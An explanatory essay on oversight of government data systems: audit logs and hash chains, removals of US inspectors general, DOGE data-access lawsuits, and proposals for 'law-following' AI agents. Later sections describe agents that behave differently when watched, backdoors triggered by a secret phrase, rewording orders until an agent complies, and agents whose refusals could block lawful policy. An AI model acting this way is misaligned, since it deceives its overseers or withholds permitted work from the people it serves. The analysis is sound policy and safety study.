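As with emergency powers, a time limit on emergency access cannot undo what someone does before it expires, so the access should allow only what the repair requires. Fixing a pension system may require changing some entries, but rarely taking a copy of the whole register off site. NIST also allows accounts of last resort that are used when networks fail and do not expire automatically. These need especially close supervision because they remain available between emergencies.

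### The cost of dividing control

Central administration can be faster and better at finding fraud. An office that held all the records and made all the decisions could stop payments to a dead person immediately, whereas the Treasury has to leave that decision to the paying agency.

US unemployment benefits during the coronavirus pandemic are the best-known evidence for this objection. GAO estimated in 2023 that fraud had cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. Each state ran its own system, and fraudsters used the same Social Security numbers to claim in several states. A shared national database might have caught many of those claims. But some of the losses happened because governments had relaxed their checks to pay people quickly, and one new programme initially let people certify their own eligibility. The fraud is therefore a reason both for states to share more information and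 to keep checks on payments.

States can share information without merging their records. A state could ask the others whether anyone had filed a claim under the same Social Security number that month and receive a yes or no, much as Estonian agencies do through X-Road. Estonia's experience suggests these exchanges can be fast, but it is a small country that built its digital services around a common identity code. Connecting dozens of older American systems would be slower and more expensive.

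The delay from dual authorisation depends mostly on how often officials have to use it. If an office makes a million payments a month and two people each spend one minute on every payment, the checks take about 33,000 hours of staff time a month. If only one payment in 10,000 needs dual approval and each person spends 20 minutes on it, the checks take about 67 hours. Small agencies may struggle even with that, because one person sometimes does several of the jobs that the rules would separate. They could borrow a second approver from another agency, and the head of the small agency would also find it harder to replace that person.

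Approvers, like other officials, can obstruct an elected government by delaying a minister's lawful policy. A deadline would reduce this problem. An approver who refused would have to give a written reason within, say, two days, and an approver from a different organisation would then decide. This would prevent officials from blocking a policy by staying silent, without letting the minister overrule a refusal alone.

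## Audit logs and the people who read them

Dividing control of a system fails if the people who share it collude. Someone else then has to find out what they did, usually from an audit log, a record of who did what in the system and when. A log is useful against a faction only if the faction cannot secretly rewrite it and the people who read it are independent enough to act on what they find. In the United States, the president removed many of the officials who read such logs in January 2025.

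### What a useful log entry contains

Suppose a clerk in a pension office opens someone's file. A useful log entry would contain:

- **Who acted:** clerk 4471, using a personal account
- **Action:** viewed the payment history
- **Record:** pension file 20816
- **Time:** 14:32 on 3 March
- **Stated purpose:** the pensioner reported a missing payment
- **Authority:** complaint 5529, which a manager assigned to the clerk that morning

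If a log records why a clerk opened a file and under what authority, an inspector can judge whether the clerk should have opened it. For example, if the stated purpose is to investigate complaint 5529, the inspector can check that the complaint exists. NIST's catalogue of security controls requires agencies to log what happened, when, where and who was involved, but lets them decide whether to record the purpose.

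Some agencies require staff to give a reason before they get powerful access. At the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between US employers and unions, IT staff must do this and get approval each time, and the highest level of access they can request lasts at most an hour. An NLRB IT employee described the procedure in a sworn statement published in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

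A faction choosing its targets would mostly query records, for example to find a journalist's address, rather than change them. A query doesn't alter the file, so the log may be the only evidence that it happened. Changes usually leave other evidence, such as a complaint from a pensioner whose payment is missing. Agencies may still be tempted to log only changes, because queries are far more numerous.

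Investigators can also use logs to clear people. GAO used the Treasury's logs to trace what each DOGE account had done, and found no sign that Marko Elez had changed any payment data.

### How a chain of hashes exposes tampering

An administrator who can write to a log may be able to edit it. Software can make such edits detectable in three steps:

1. It computes a hash of each entry. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can practically find another text with the same fingerprint.
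2. It includes the previous fingerprint when it computes the next one, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.
3. It regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as a court or the legislature's auditor.

In a toy version, the log system computes each fingerprint by tripling the previous one, adding the number of the file someone opened, and keeping the last three digits, starting from zero. An administrator opens an opposition politician's file, number 388, and later changes the log entry to 245.

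| Entry | File opened | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clerk A | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| 2. Clerk B | 507 | 149 | 149 |
| 3. Administrator | 388, changed to 245 | 835 | 692 |
| 4. Clerk A | 162 | 667 | 238 |

If the administrator changes only the file number, anyone who repeats the sum for the third entry will get 692 instead of the 835 in the log. The administrator could recompute the later fingerprints too, which would make the log look consistent, but its last fingerprint would then be 238 and would not match the 667 held by the outside body.

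The toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing the last file number from 162 to 591 would bring the final fingerprint back to 667. A real hash function is meant to prevent this.

A fingerprint reveals nothing about any pensioner, so an agency can even publish it. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a weekly fingerprint of its customers' records in the classified pages of The New York Times, so a forger would have had to alter every printed copy.

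However, a fingerprint cannot restore the original entry. The outside body needs a full copy of the log to do that, and the copy is itself sensitive because it shows whose files officials have opened. An administrator can also alter, without detection, any entry logged since the office last sent a fingerprint. Sending one every hour limits this to at most an hour's entries.

### What logs miss

A log records misuse but does not prevent it. The Treasury noticed the next day that Elez had been given write access by mistake, and someone who meant harm could have deleted a great deal by then. Logs also do not track data after it leaves the system. The Social Security Administration could not tell what DOGE staff had put on the unapproved server, and no log records an official photographing a screen.

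Logging also fails if someone switches it off. To catch this, the system can send the outside body a signal every minute, even when there is nothing to log. If the signals stop for an hour, the outside body should ask why, although the cause may only be a broken connection.

Logs can also help a faction. An official who opens a file to gather evidence for a court or a newspaper leaves an entry in the log, and a leader looking for the source of a leak can search for that entry. Agencies therefore have reason to limit who can read the log and to record who does.

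### Logging AI agents

AI agents often work through shared accounts that belong to a program rather than a person. If 500 copies of an agent use one account, the log will show that "claims-agent" opened a file, but not which copy opened it or who started the task. Each copy needs its own identity, and each log entry should name the official who started the task, even if one agent passed the work to another.

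An agent's actions also reveal little without its instructions. If an administrator secretly told benefit agents to demand extra proof from patients of certain clinics, a log of actions would show only routine refusals. To find the cause, a reader would need the instructions in force that day, the name of whoever last edited them, the model version, and the files the agent read. The agency could store each set of instructions once and put its hash in every log entry. Entries made after an edit would then carry a different hash. The agent's own explanation of its decision is weaker evidence, because a model may leave out what influenced it.

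Agents also produce more log entries than people can read. If agents handle a million claims and look up 40 records for each, they generate 40 million entries. A person who spent five seconds on each would need about 56,000 hours, or 28 years of full-time work. Software therefore has to do most of the reading. If it runs on the same model as the agents, it may miss the same errors they do, which is also a risk when agents approve one another's payments.

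### Why most alarms are false

Suppose staff at a benefits agency make 10 million queries a month, 100 of them improper. Monitoring software flags 90% of the improper queries and only 0.1% of the proper ones. It therefore produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If each flag takes half an hour to check, the agency needs about 30 people checking flags full time, and they may soon start dismissing them without much thought.

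Counting flags by account helps a lot. If 5,000 employees made those queries, each would average two false flags a month. An employee who made all 100 improper queries would have about 92 flags and would be easy to spot.

This stops working if a faction spreads its queries among 100 employees, or if all the queries come from AI agents that share an account. The shared account would have about 10,090 flags instead of 10,000, and the number of false flags alone could easily vary by that much from month to month.

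### Estonia's data tracker

Estonia lets people help check the logs of who has viewed their records. Its Data Tracker, which started in 2017 on the state's online portal, shows residents which agencies have looked up their data in participating databases, and when. Patients can also see who has opened their health records. They know when they saw a doctor, information that monitoring software may lack, so they can often recognise an improper query immediately.

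Some people check the logs and have complained about queries they could not explain. Estonia's data protection authority has acted against police officers and health workers who looked up relatives, former partners or acquaintances without a work reason.

Those cases mostly involved individuals acting out of curiosity. An organised search would be harder to notice, because each person would see only a single query from an agency that might plausibly need their data. To detect the pattern, they would have to compare their logs. If 200 members of an opposition party found that the same office had opened all their files on the same night, they would have strong evidence of a political search. But not every database shows people who has queried their data, and the police can hide queries that belong to an investigation. A faction that controlled the police could therefore hide a political search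 by calling it an investigation.

### Inspectors general, audit offices and data protection authorities

Most residents cannot demand an agency's full logs, so they rely on official bodies that can. US inspectors general work inside the agencies they oversee, which gives them good access to records. They can issue subpoenas, and under a 1978 law agency officials may not stop them from opening or carrying out an investigation, according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. But the president can remove many inspectors general.

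Audit offices such as GAO usually answer to the legislature, so the president has less control over them, but agencies can more easily deny them access. A GAO employee told NOTUS that the office had not started a couple of jobs in 2025 because they "were not going to go anywhere". Staff were looking for ways to get information from former agency employees instead.

European Union countries also have data protection authorities, which can inspect records and order agencies to stop using them. EU law requires these authorities to be independent, but a determined government can still undermine their independence. Hungary's Fidesz government abolished the data protection commissioner's office at the end of 2011, nearly three years before the commissioner's term was due to end. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this illegal in 2014, but the commissioner did not return to the post. The United States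 has no general authority of this kind.

### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general. A two-sentence email gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Agency heads then cut off the inspectors general from devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The inspectors general therefore also lost access to any logs they had been examining.

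The Inspector General Act (IGA) lets a president remove an inspector general only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. Trump gave neither when he fired 17 inspectors general, and eight of them sued. Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025. CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* quotes her finding: "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious." But she refused to reinstate them, because the president could give notice and remove them again 30 days later. She found that losing those 30 days was not the kind of irreparable harm that would justify an order.

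A month's notice would still have given Congress time to object and the inspectors general time to secure evidence and hand over open cases. If the only penalty for skipping the notice is back pay, a faction would probably accept it.

Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court decided another case about the president's power to dismiss officials. In June 2026 the Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The inspectors general have a narrower claim, since the law they rely on restricts only how a president removes them. In July, Reyes told both sides to prepare their requests for a final ruling.

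The Supreme Court's decision could also affect inspectors general whom the president does not appoint. At smaller agencies such as the NLRB, the agency's leaders choose the inspector general, and a president who can replace those leaders at will has indirect influence over the choice.

### Oversight since the removals

In the six months to March 2026, inspectors general in cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than the average for 2020 to 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). By May, their offices had on average 19% fewer staff than in December 2024.

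A 43-day government shutdown during those six months may explain part of the fall. It is less likely to explain why investigative reports fell most steeply at the three offices that lost the most staff. One of them, the Treasury's office, audited the payment systems after DOGE's visit. It lost 31% of its staff and issued 55% fewer investigative reports.

There is also evidence that some new inspectors general are less independent. Cheryl Mason advised the veterans affairs secretary before becoming the department's inspector general. NOTUS reports that she ended public alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff. Mason confirmed the change, calling the alerts burdensome, but said she alone makes final decisions and her office remains independent. The Labor Department's inspector general, a former Republican congressman, told a campaign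 audience to vote for every Republican they could find. Much of the other evidence comes from unnamed employees. The White House says the president is restoring integrity and his nominees are highly qualified.

Many inspector general (IG) posts are vacant, although the counts differ. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* found that 55% of the 38 presidentially appointed posts were vacant at the end of 2025. Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs* later put the figure at over 70%, up from 32% when Trump took office. The Senate may soon fill several of these posts. Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026) reports that committees took up six nominees in one week, shortly before Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. One nominee co-wrote a chapter on managing the bureaucracy for Project 2025,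 a conservative plan for Trump's second term.

Inspectors general also need oversight, and the existing arrangements have worked badly. A committee of their own council investigates complaints against them. GAO reviewed five of the committee's investigations and found that they took between 427 and 1,246 days. The committee did not always give Congress the updates that the law requires after 150 days.

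The White House budget office has moved to cut off the council's funding. According to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*, a lawyer for one inspector general whom the committee had accused of misconduct argues that the budget office has the authority to do this, and objects that the council has no chain of command to the president. That is a fair concern about accountability, but a watchdog that answers to the president is poorly placed to investigate the president's own staff.

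### The labour board whistleblower

In April 2025, Daniel Berulis, who helped run the NLRB's cloud systems, told Congress that DOGE staff had probably taken sensitive data in March. In his sworn statement, which Whistleblower Aid submitted, he said a manager had told him on 3 March to keep no records of the accounts created for DOGE. The accounts were to have more power than the chief information officer's, including the ability to hide or delete logs.

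Over the next few days, Berulis found that a network monitoring tool was off and that a large section of records was missing. About 10 gigabytes of data had left the board's case management system, which holds information about unions, companies and people with open cases. He also reported more than 20 blocked login attempts from an address in Russia, apparently with the correct password for a new account. The board's security chief decided to report a breach to the government's cyber response team, but Berulis says instructions then came from above to drop the report.

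The board's spokesperson denied that DOGE had asked for or received access and said an internal investigation had found no breach, according to MPR News' *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025).

GAO later examined DOGE's access to the board's systems, but only from 16 April to 25 July 2025. It left out March to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general. During the period GAO examined, two DOGE staff had accounts but never collected their laptops, and the sign-in logs showed no use of the accounts. This is strong evidence that they didn't reach the other systems in that period, because they needed these accounts to do so. It has almost no bearing on March, as Berulis's lawyers pointed out in a statement to Nextgov/FCW.

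The board had also deleted the accounts on individual systems by the time GAO asked to see them, so GAO could not confirm how much access those accounts had given. A Wired article, quoted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), concluded that the records of what DOGE had accessed were gone. GAO did not go that far, since the sign-in logs survived.

An empty log for March would not support the board's denial, because Berulis alleges that someone had turned off the logging. Missing records do not prove his account either, since the gaps could have other causes. The board's monitoring was immature, and nobody audited its generic administrator accounts. Berulis himself wrote that the missing logs made it impossible to prove exactly what data had left.

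Some of his better evidence came from records kept for other purposes. The board's cloud bill rose by 8% in a month although no new resources appeared on it, which could mean that someone had created an expensive resource, used it and quickly deleted it. Microsoft, which hosted the system, may have its own records. If the board had been sending fingerprints of its logs and regular signals to an outside body, investigators would at least know when the logging stopped and whether anyone had edited the remaining logs.

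The inspector general had opened the investigation by May 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Labor watchdog opens investigation into DOGE whistleblower claims after NPR reporting* (2025). It was still open in July 2026, 15 months after Berulis came forward.

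## Courts, legislation and the duty to refuse

US inspectors general can report that an agency broke the law, but they cannot order it to stop. Courts can issue such an order, but they usually act only after the misuse has begun. An official who refuses an unlawful order can prevent the harm, and some legal scholars want AI agents to refuse unlawful orders too.

### What a court can order

Suppose an agency unlawfully gives a faction's staff a copy of a pensioner's file. A court has four main remedies:

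| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Blocks further access, for now or permanently | A higher court can suspend it |
| Declaration | Establishes that the access was illegal | It does not recover the file |
| Deletion order | Requires whoever holds copies to destroy them | The court has to rely on the holders to find every copy |
| Damages | Compensates the pensioner | The pensioner may be unable to prove a loss |

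To get any of these from a US federal court, the pensioner first needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A stopped pension clearly qualifies. It is less obvious that someone is injured when strangers gain access to their file, and the person may never learn that it happened.

On 10 April 2026, nine of the 15 judges in a case before the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that DOGE's access to Social Security data injured people, according to *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026). They compared the access to rifling through someone's wallet, which is a legal wrong even if the intruder takes nothing. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) reports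 that Judge Julius Richardson disagreed, arguing that the wallet case involves snooping on a particular person, whereas DOGE staff had general access to a vast database.

A different group of nine judges nevertheless cancelled the injunction. According to the lead opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration* (2026), an early injunction should prevent only harm that a court cannot repair later, and damages or a permanent order might still repair this harm. But the Supreme Court has limited damages under the Privacy Act to people who can prove a financial loss, so someone who lost only their privacy would probably get nothing. Any damages would also come from public funds, not from the officials responsible. A proposed class action over federal employees' data, which survived a request for reconsideration in 2026 according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy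 Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*, may show how much damages can achieve.

The lead opinion noted that the Social Security injunction could not "currently protect anyone from anything" because the Supreme Court had already suspended it. Judge Ellen Hollander had also paused the case in August 2025 to await the appeal. In January 2026 the government admitted that some of its earlier evidence was wrong. Hollander let the plaintiffs start seeking documents and testimony in April, and in June she refused the government's request to withdraw that permission (Hollander, 2026, *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*). If officials give a court false information, the court may decide whether to protect people before anyone has questioned those officials under oath.

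### The personnel records case

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, holds records on tens of millions of current and former federal workers and applicants. The records include bank details, health information and facts about relatives, which a faction could use to pressure officials.

OPM's leaders demanded access for DOGE staff in an urgent call on the evening of the president's inauguration, 20 January 2025. About 20 people soon had access, most of them as administrators. Only four had first completed the agency's security training, according to *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). The unions that sued allege in their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (American Federation of Government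 Employees, 2026) that OPM also removed career IT staff's permissions, so those staff could not see what the new users were doing.

The Privacy Act lets an agency share records with its own employees if they need them for their work. The government argued that DOGE staff were OPM employees who needed the records to modernise its systems. But on 27 January the acting director, Charles Ezell, had written that "we don't have immediate plans to change anything", though he added that the agency might need to move quickly. An expert witness for the unions said that the staff didn't need to see the records to modernise the systems, and compared the work to modernising bank vaults.

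Judges disagreed about whether to block DOGE's access at OPM. A Maryland court blocked it on 24 February 2025, but the Fourth Circuit suspended that injunction on 7 April. A divided panel later cancelled the injunction, reasoning that someone who modernises an agency's software could well need administrator access. The full court declined to reconsider in April 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *4th Circ. Won't Rehear Spat Over DOGE's Agency Data Access*). In New York, Judge Denise Cote heard testimony from one of the unions' experts and OPM's chief information officer before ruling for the unions. She issued an injunction on 20 June 2025, five months after the access began.

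On 20 October 2026, Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure and its requirement that agencies keep records secure. Cote found that the government had not explained why this modernisation required personal data when earlier projects had not, as FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports. The unions lost a separate claim that DOGE itself had exceeded its legal powers, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). The Privacy Act does not let courts block this kind of disclosure, so the unions had to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to set aside illegal agency decisions.

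The government mostly argued that the case was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide. It said no DOGE staff still had access to the plaintiffs' data, DOGE's temporary organisation had closed, and OPM had new procedures. Cote replied that the closure "narrows, but does not eliminate" the chance of a repeat, because the president's order and the DOGE Service remain in force. The timing of OPM's changes also suggested the agency was responding to court deadlines. Courts have good reason not to rule on disputes that are really over, but if stopping were always enough to end a case, an agency could break the law for a year, stop just before judgment and start again later.

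Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. The unions want OPM to list every disclosure, repair its security and make sure DOGE staff delete any copies they hold. They also want a ban on giving people access merely in case they need it later. The government says OPM found no evidence that anyone extracted or improperly shared the plaintiffs' data. The unions reply that OPM chose not to investigate, although its former chief information officer had testified that employees extracted personal information for DOGE staff at least twice. A deletion order would be hard to enforce without knowing who has copies, as the court in the Medicaid case discovered.

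### How long the courts took

The table compares this case with the disputes over tax addresses, Social Security data and SAVE, the citizenship-checking system.

| Case | Access or sharing began | First block in the case | Block suspended | Latest major ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel records | 20 January 2025 | 20 June 2025 | – | 20 October 2026 |
| Tax addresses | August 2025 | November 2025 | – | 8 September 2026 |
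| Social Security data | February 2025 | 20 March 2025 | 6 June 2025 | 10 April 2026 |
| SAVE | 22 May 2025 | 22 June 2026 | 25 September 2026 | 25 September 2026 |

The Social Security case produced the fastest block, after about a month, but that block lasted only 11 weeks. SAVE ran for 13 months before a court stopped it. A faction can copy a database in minutes or hours, so even a one-month delay gives it plenty of time. Courts have a better chance of preventing continuing harm, such as an agency withholding monthly payments, because a ruling can still restore the next payment.

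### The Dutch SyRI judgment

A Dutch court went further than these American courts and struck down the law behind System Risk Indication (SyRI). The system let Dutch agencies combine up to 17 categories of data, including people's work, benefits, taxes and housing. Software compared the data with a secret risk model and flagged addresses where someone might be committing fraud. Agencies used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

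Civil rights groups sued in 2018. They could establish standing more easily than American plaintiffs because Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of a general interest. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but objected that people could not find out whether SyRI had profiled them or check how the model worked, and that this secrecy could hide discrimination.

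The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. Later that year, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had unlawfully used nationality when assessing childcare benefit claims. The office had wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, often for large sums, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The SyRI judgment could not have prevented the scandal, because it concerned a different system.

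Parliament then passed a new law, which critics called "Super SyRI", allowing certain partnerships of public bodies to combine data to fight organised crime and fraud. Most of it took effect in March 2025. The law names the partnerships and adds safeguards, so the judgment improved the rules. But a court that finds a law too vague can't stop parliament from writing a more precise one, and it probably shouldn't have that power in a democracy.

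### Officials' duties to object

German law requires officials who doubt that an order is lawful to object, through a procedure called remonstration:

1. The official tells their immediate superior.
2. If the superior upholds the order, the official takes the objection to the next superior.
3. If that person confirms the order, the official must carry it out but is no longer personally responsible. The official can ask for the confirmation in writing.

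Officials must still refuse if the order violates human dignity, or if they can recognise that obeying would be an offence.

Remonstration makes it harder to give an unlawful order quietly, since a second manager must approve the order and may have to sign it. A faction that controls both managers can still get the order carried out, because many abuses of administrative systems are not obvious crimes. An official ordered to audit an opposition charity over a genuine mistake in its accounts could object twice but would then have to obey.

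US law has no similar general procedure. Instead, it bars agencies from punishing employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. Employees who disclose wrongdoing are protected if they reasonably believe it occurred. The provision on refusing orders does not mention reasonable belief, so employees who refuse bear more of the risk if they are wrong about the law. Disclosing may therefore be safer than refusing, although employees who disclose classified information to a newspaper are not protected.

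These protections also depend on bodies that the president can influence. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, whose head President Trump fired in February 2025. The board that hears employees' cases then went about six months that year without enough members to decide appeals. In February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management issued a rule that lets the president move an estimated 50,000 policy-influencing posts into a category in which employees generally cannot appeal against dismissal.

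The administration has also dismissed an immigration judge, relying directly on Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers. In December 2026 a federal judge let a challenge to that dismissal proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). If courts accept the administration's argument for many other posts, Congress may be unable to protect the people who hold them, including those who refuse unlawful orders.

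An official who is fired for refusing an order and wins in court two years later may get back pay and their old job, but by then someone else has probably carried out the order. At the Treasury, David Lebryk's refusal to give DOGE access delayed it by days at most.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose giving AI agents a similar duty. A law-following AI would be loyal to its principal, the person or body it works for, but would refuse to break certain laws, even under orders. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that benefits its principal.

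The law currently imposes duties only on people and organisations, so an AI agent cannot break it. One proposal would therefore make agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. In the past, scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Current models can read statutes and court rulings with some reliability, so developers could train them to follow the law in general.

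*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, gives the example of agents that choose whose taxes to audit. An AI henchman could pick the government's opponents without leaving any record of a decision to target them. A law-following agent would refuse to select people for their political views, because this would violate the Constitution, but it could carry out a lawful order to audit everyone who files late.

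The proposal would require agents to follow only some laws, mainly constitutional and criminal law and basic rules against harming others. It is strongest for agents that use the state's coercive powers, such as surveillance and prosecution. A preprint of *Law-Following AI* (2025) adds that agents should sometimes be able to take actions that might turn out to be illegal, because otherwise they could do little whenever the law was unclear.

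Refusing to act can also be illegal. If an agent is unsure whether it may pay a pension, holding back the money might break the law and harm the pensioner. Agents that run payments would need a way to refer doubtful cases quickly to a person and, where possible, keep paying in the meantime.

### Who decides what the law is

Under the proposal, legislatures would still write the law and courts would still interpret it. An agent would look up the relevant statutes and rulings, and could consult lawyers in hard cases.

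The difficult cases arise when a president's lawyers and a court disagree, or when no court has ruled. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a legal requirement for law-following AI might intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments that it would not, but want to make them airtight. If agents had to accept every opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, a faction that controlled the office could authorise almost anything, but agents free to ignore those opinions could overrule the government's own lawyers. As a compromise, agents could follow the office's opinions unless a court had ruled otherwise.

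The research agenda in Lawfare asks whether government AI could automatically comply with court orders. In the Social Security case, a DOGE staffer searched the agency's master file after Hollander had blocked access. Software that had received her order could have rejected the search. It would also have had to restore access when the Supreme Court suspended the injunction, so automatic compliance would not always protect privacy.

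### How to check that an agent follows the law

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make law-following a condition of funding for government AI agents. Agencies would have to prove that an agent had passed a specified test before using it. Suing afterwards is a weaker safeguard, because legal immunities often protect the government and its officials. *Law-Following AI* also considers technical barriers that would keep lawless agents off large computing systems, and "nullification rules", which might, for example, cancel the legal effect of a decision made by an agent that had not passed the test.

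If an agent refused all 3,000 varied unlawful orders in a test, the testers could be about 95% confident that it would obey fewer than one in 1,000 such orders. But if it did obey one in 1,000, an administrator who reworded an order 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting it obeyed at least once, if the attempts were independent. The agency would therefore need to limit repeated attempts and report them to someone outside the agency.

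The test could also miss deliberate deception. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that an agent may behave differently when it knows people are watching, or may have a backdoor that switches off its legal limits when a user enters a secret phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase are very unlikely to find the backdoor by giving the agent ordinary orders, so they would also need to inspect how the developer trained the model and check that the agency is still running the version that passed.

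### Procurement rules and developer policies in 2026

No US statute appears to require law-following AI yet. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. These terms limit the supplier's power to restrict how the government uses a model. They do not require the model to refuse an unlawful order, and in practice they leave the government to judge what is lawful.

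Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to drop its bans on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government told agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic sued. The dispute shows that a supplier can resist a government's demands, but the government can retaliate by switching to other suppliers.

In the same month as Hegseth's order, Anthropic published a "constitution" describing how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them even if the request comes from Anthropic. This comes close to asking an AI model to withhold official cooperation. It also goes beyond law-following AI, because Claude is meant to consider whether power is accountable and fairly gained as well as whether an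 action is legal. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it.

### Objections to AI that refuses

A duty to refuse could give AI developers power over elected governments. A company that trains an agent to follow the law has to choose which laws matter and what the agent should do when they conflict. If thousands of officials use the same model, a mistake by the company could block a lawful policy everywhere, and voters could not remove the people responsible for the mistake. Congress could reduce this risk by choosing the laws itself and having an independent body test whether agents follow them. That body would need protection from capture, much like an inspector general.

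Courts would gain power too, because AI agents would carry out their orders immediately. Courts already have the legal authority to bind agencies, so AI agents would mainly make it harder for agencies to ignore court orders. But a single judge's mistaken order could have larger effects before a higher court corrected it.

Law-following agents would do little to stop a faction that can change the law, as Hitler's government did in 1933. Training agents to follow ethical principles as well might help, but O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think relying too heavily on a developer's values would provoke a political backlash. They prefer the law as a starting point because elected legislatures write it and courts interpret it in public. That reasoning is persuasive while elections and courts still work. If a faction had captured both, only an agent with some values of its own would have a reason to refuse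 its orders.
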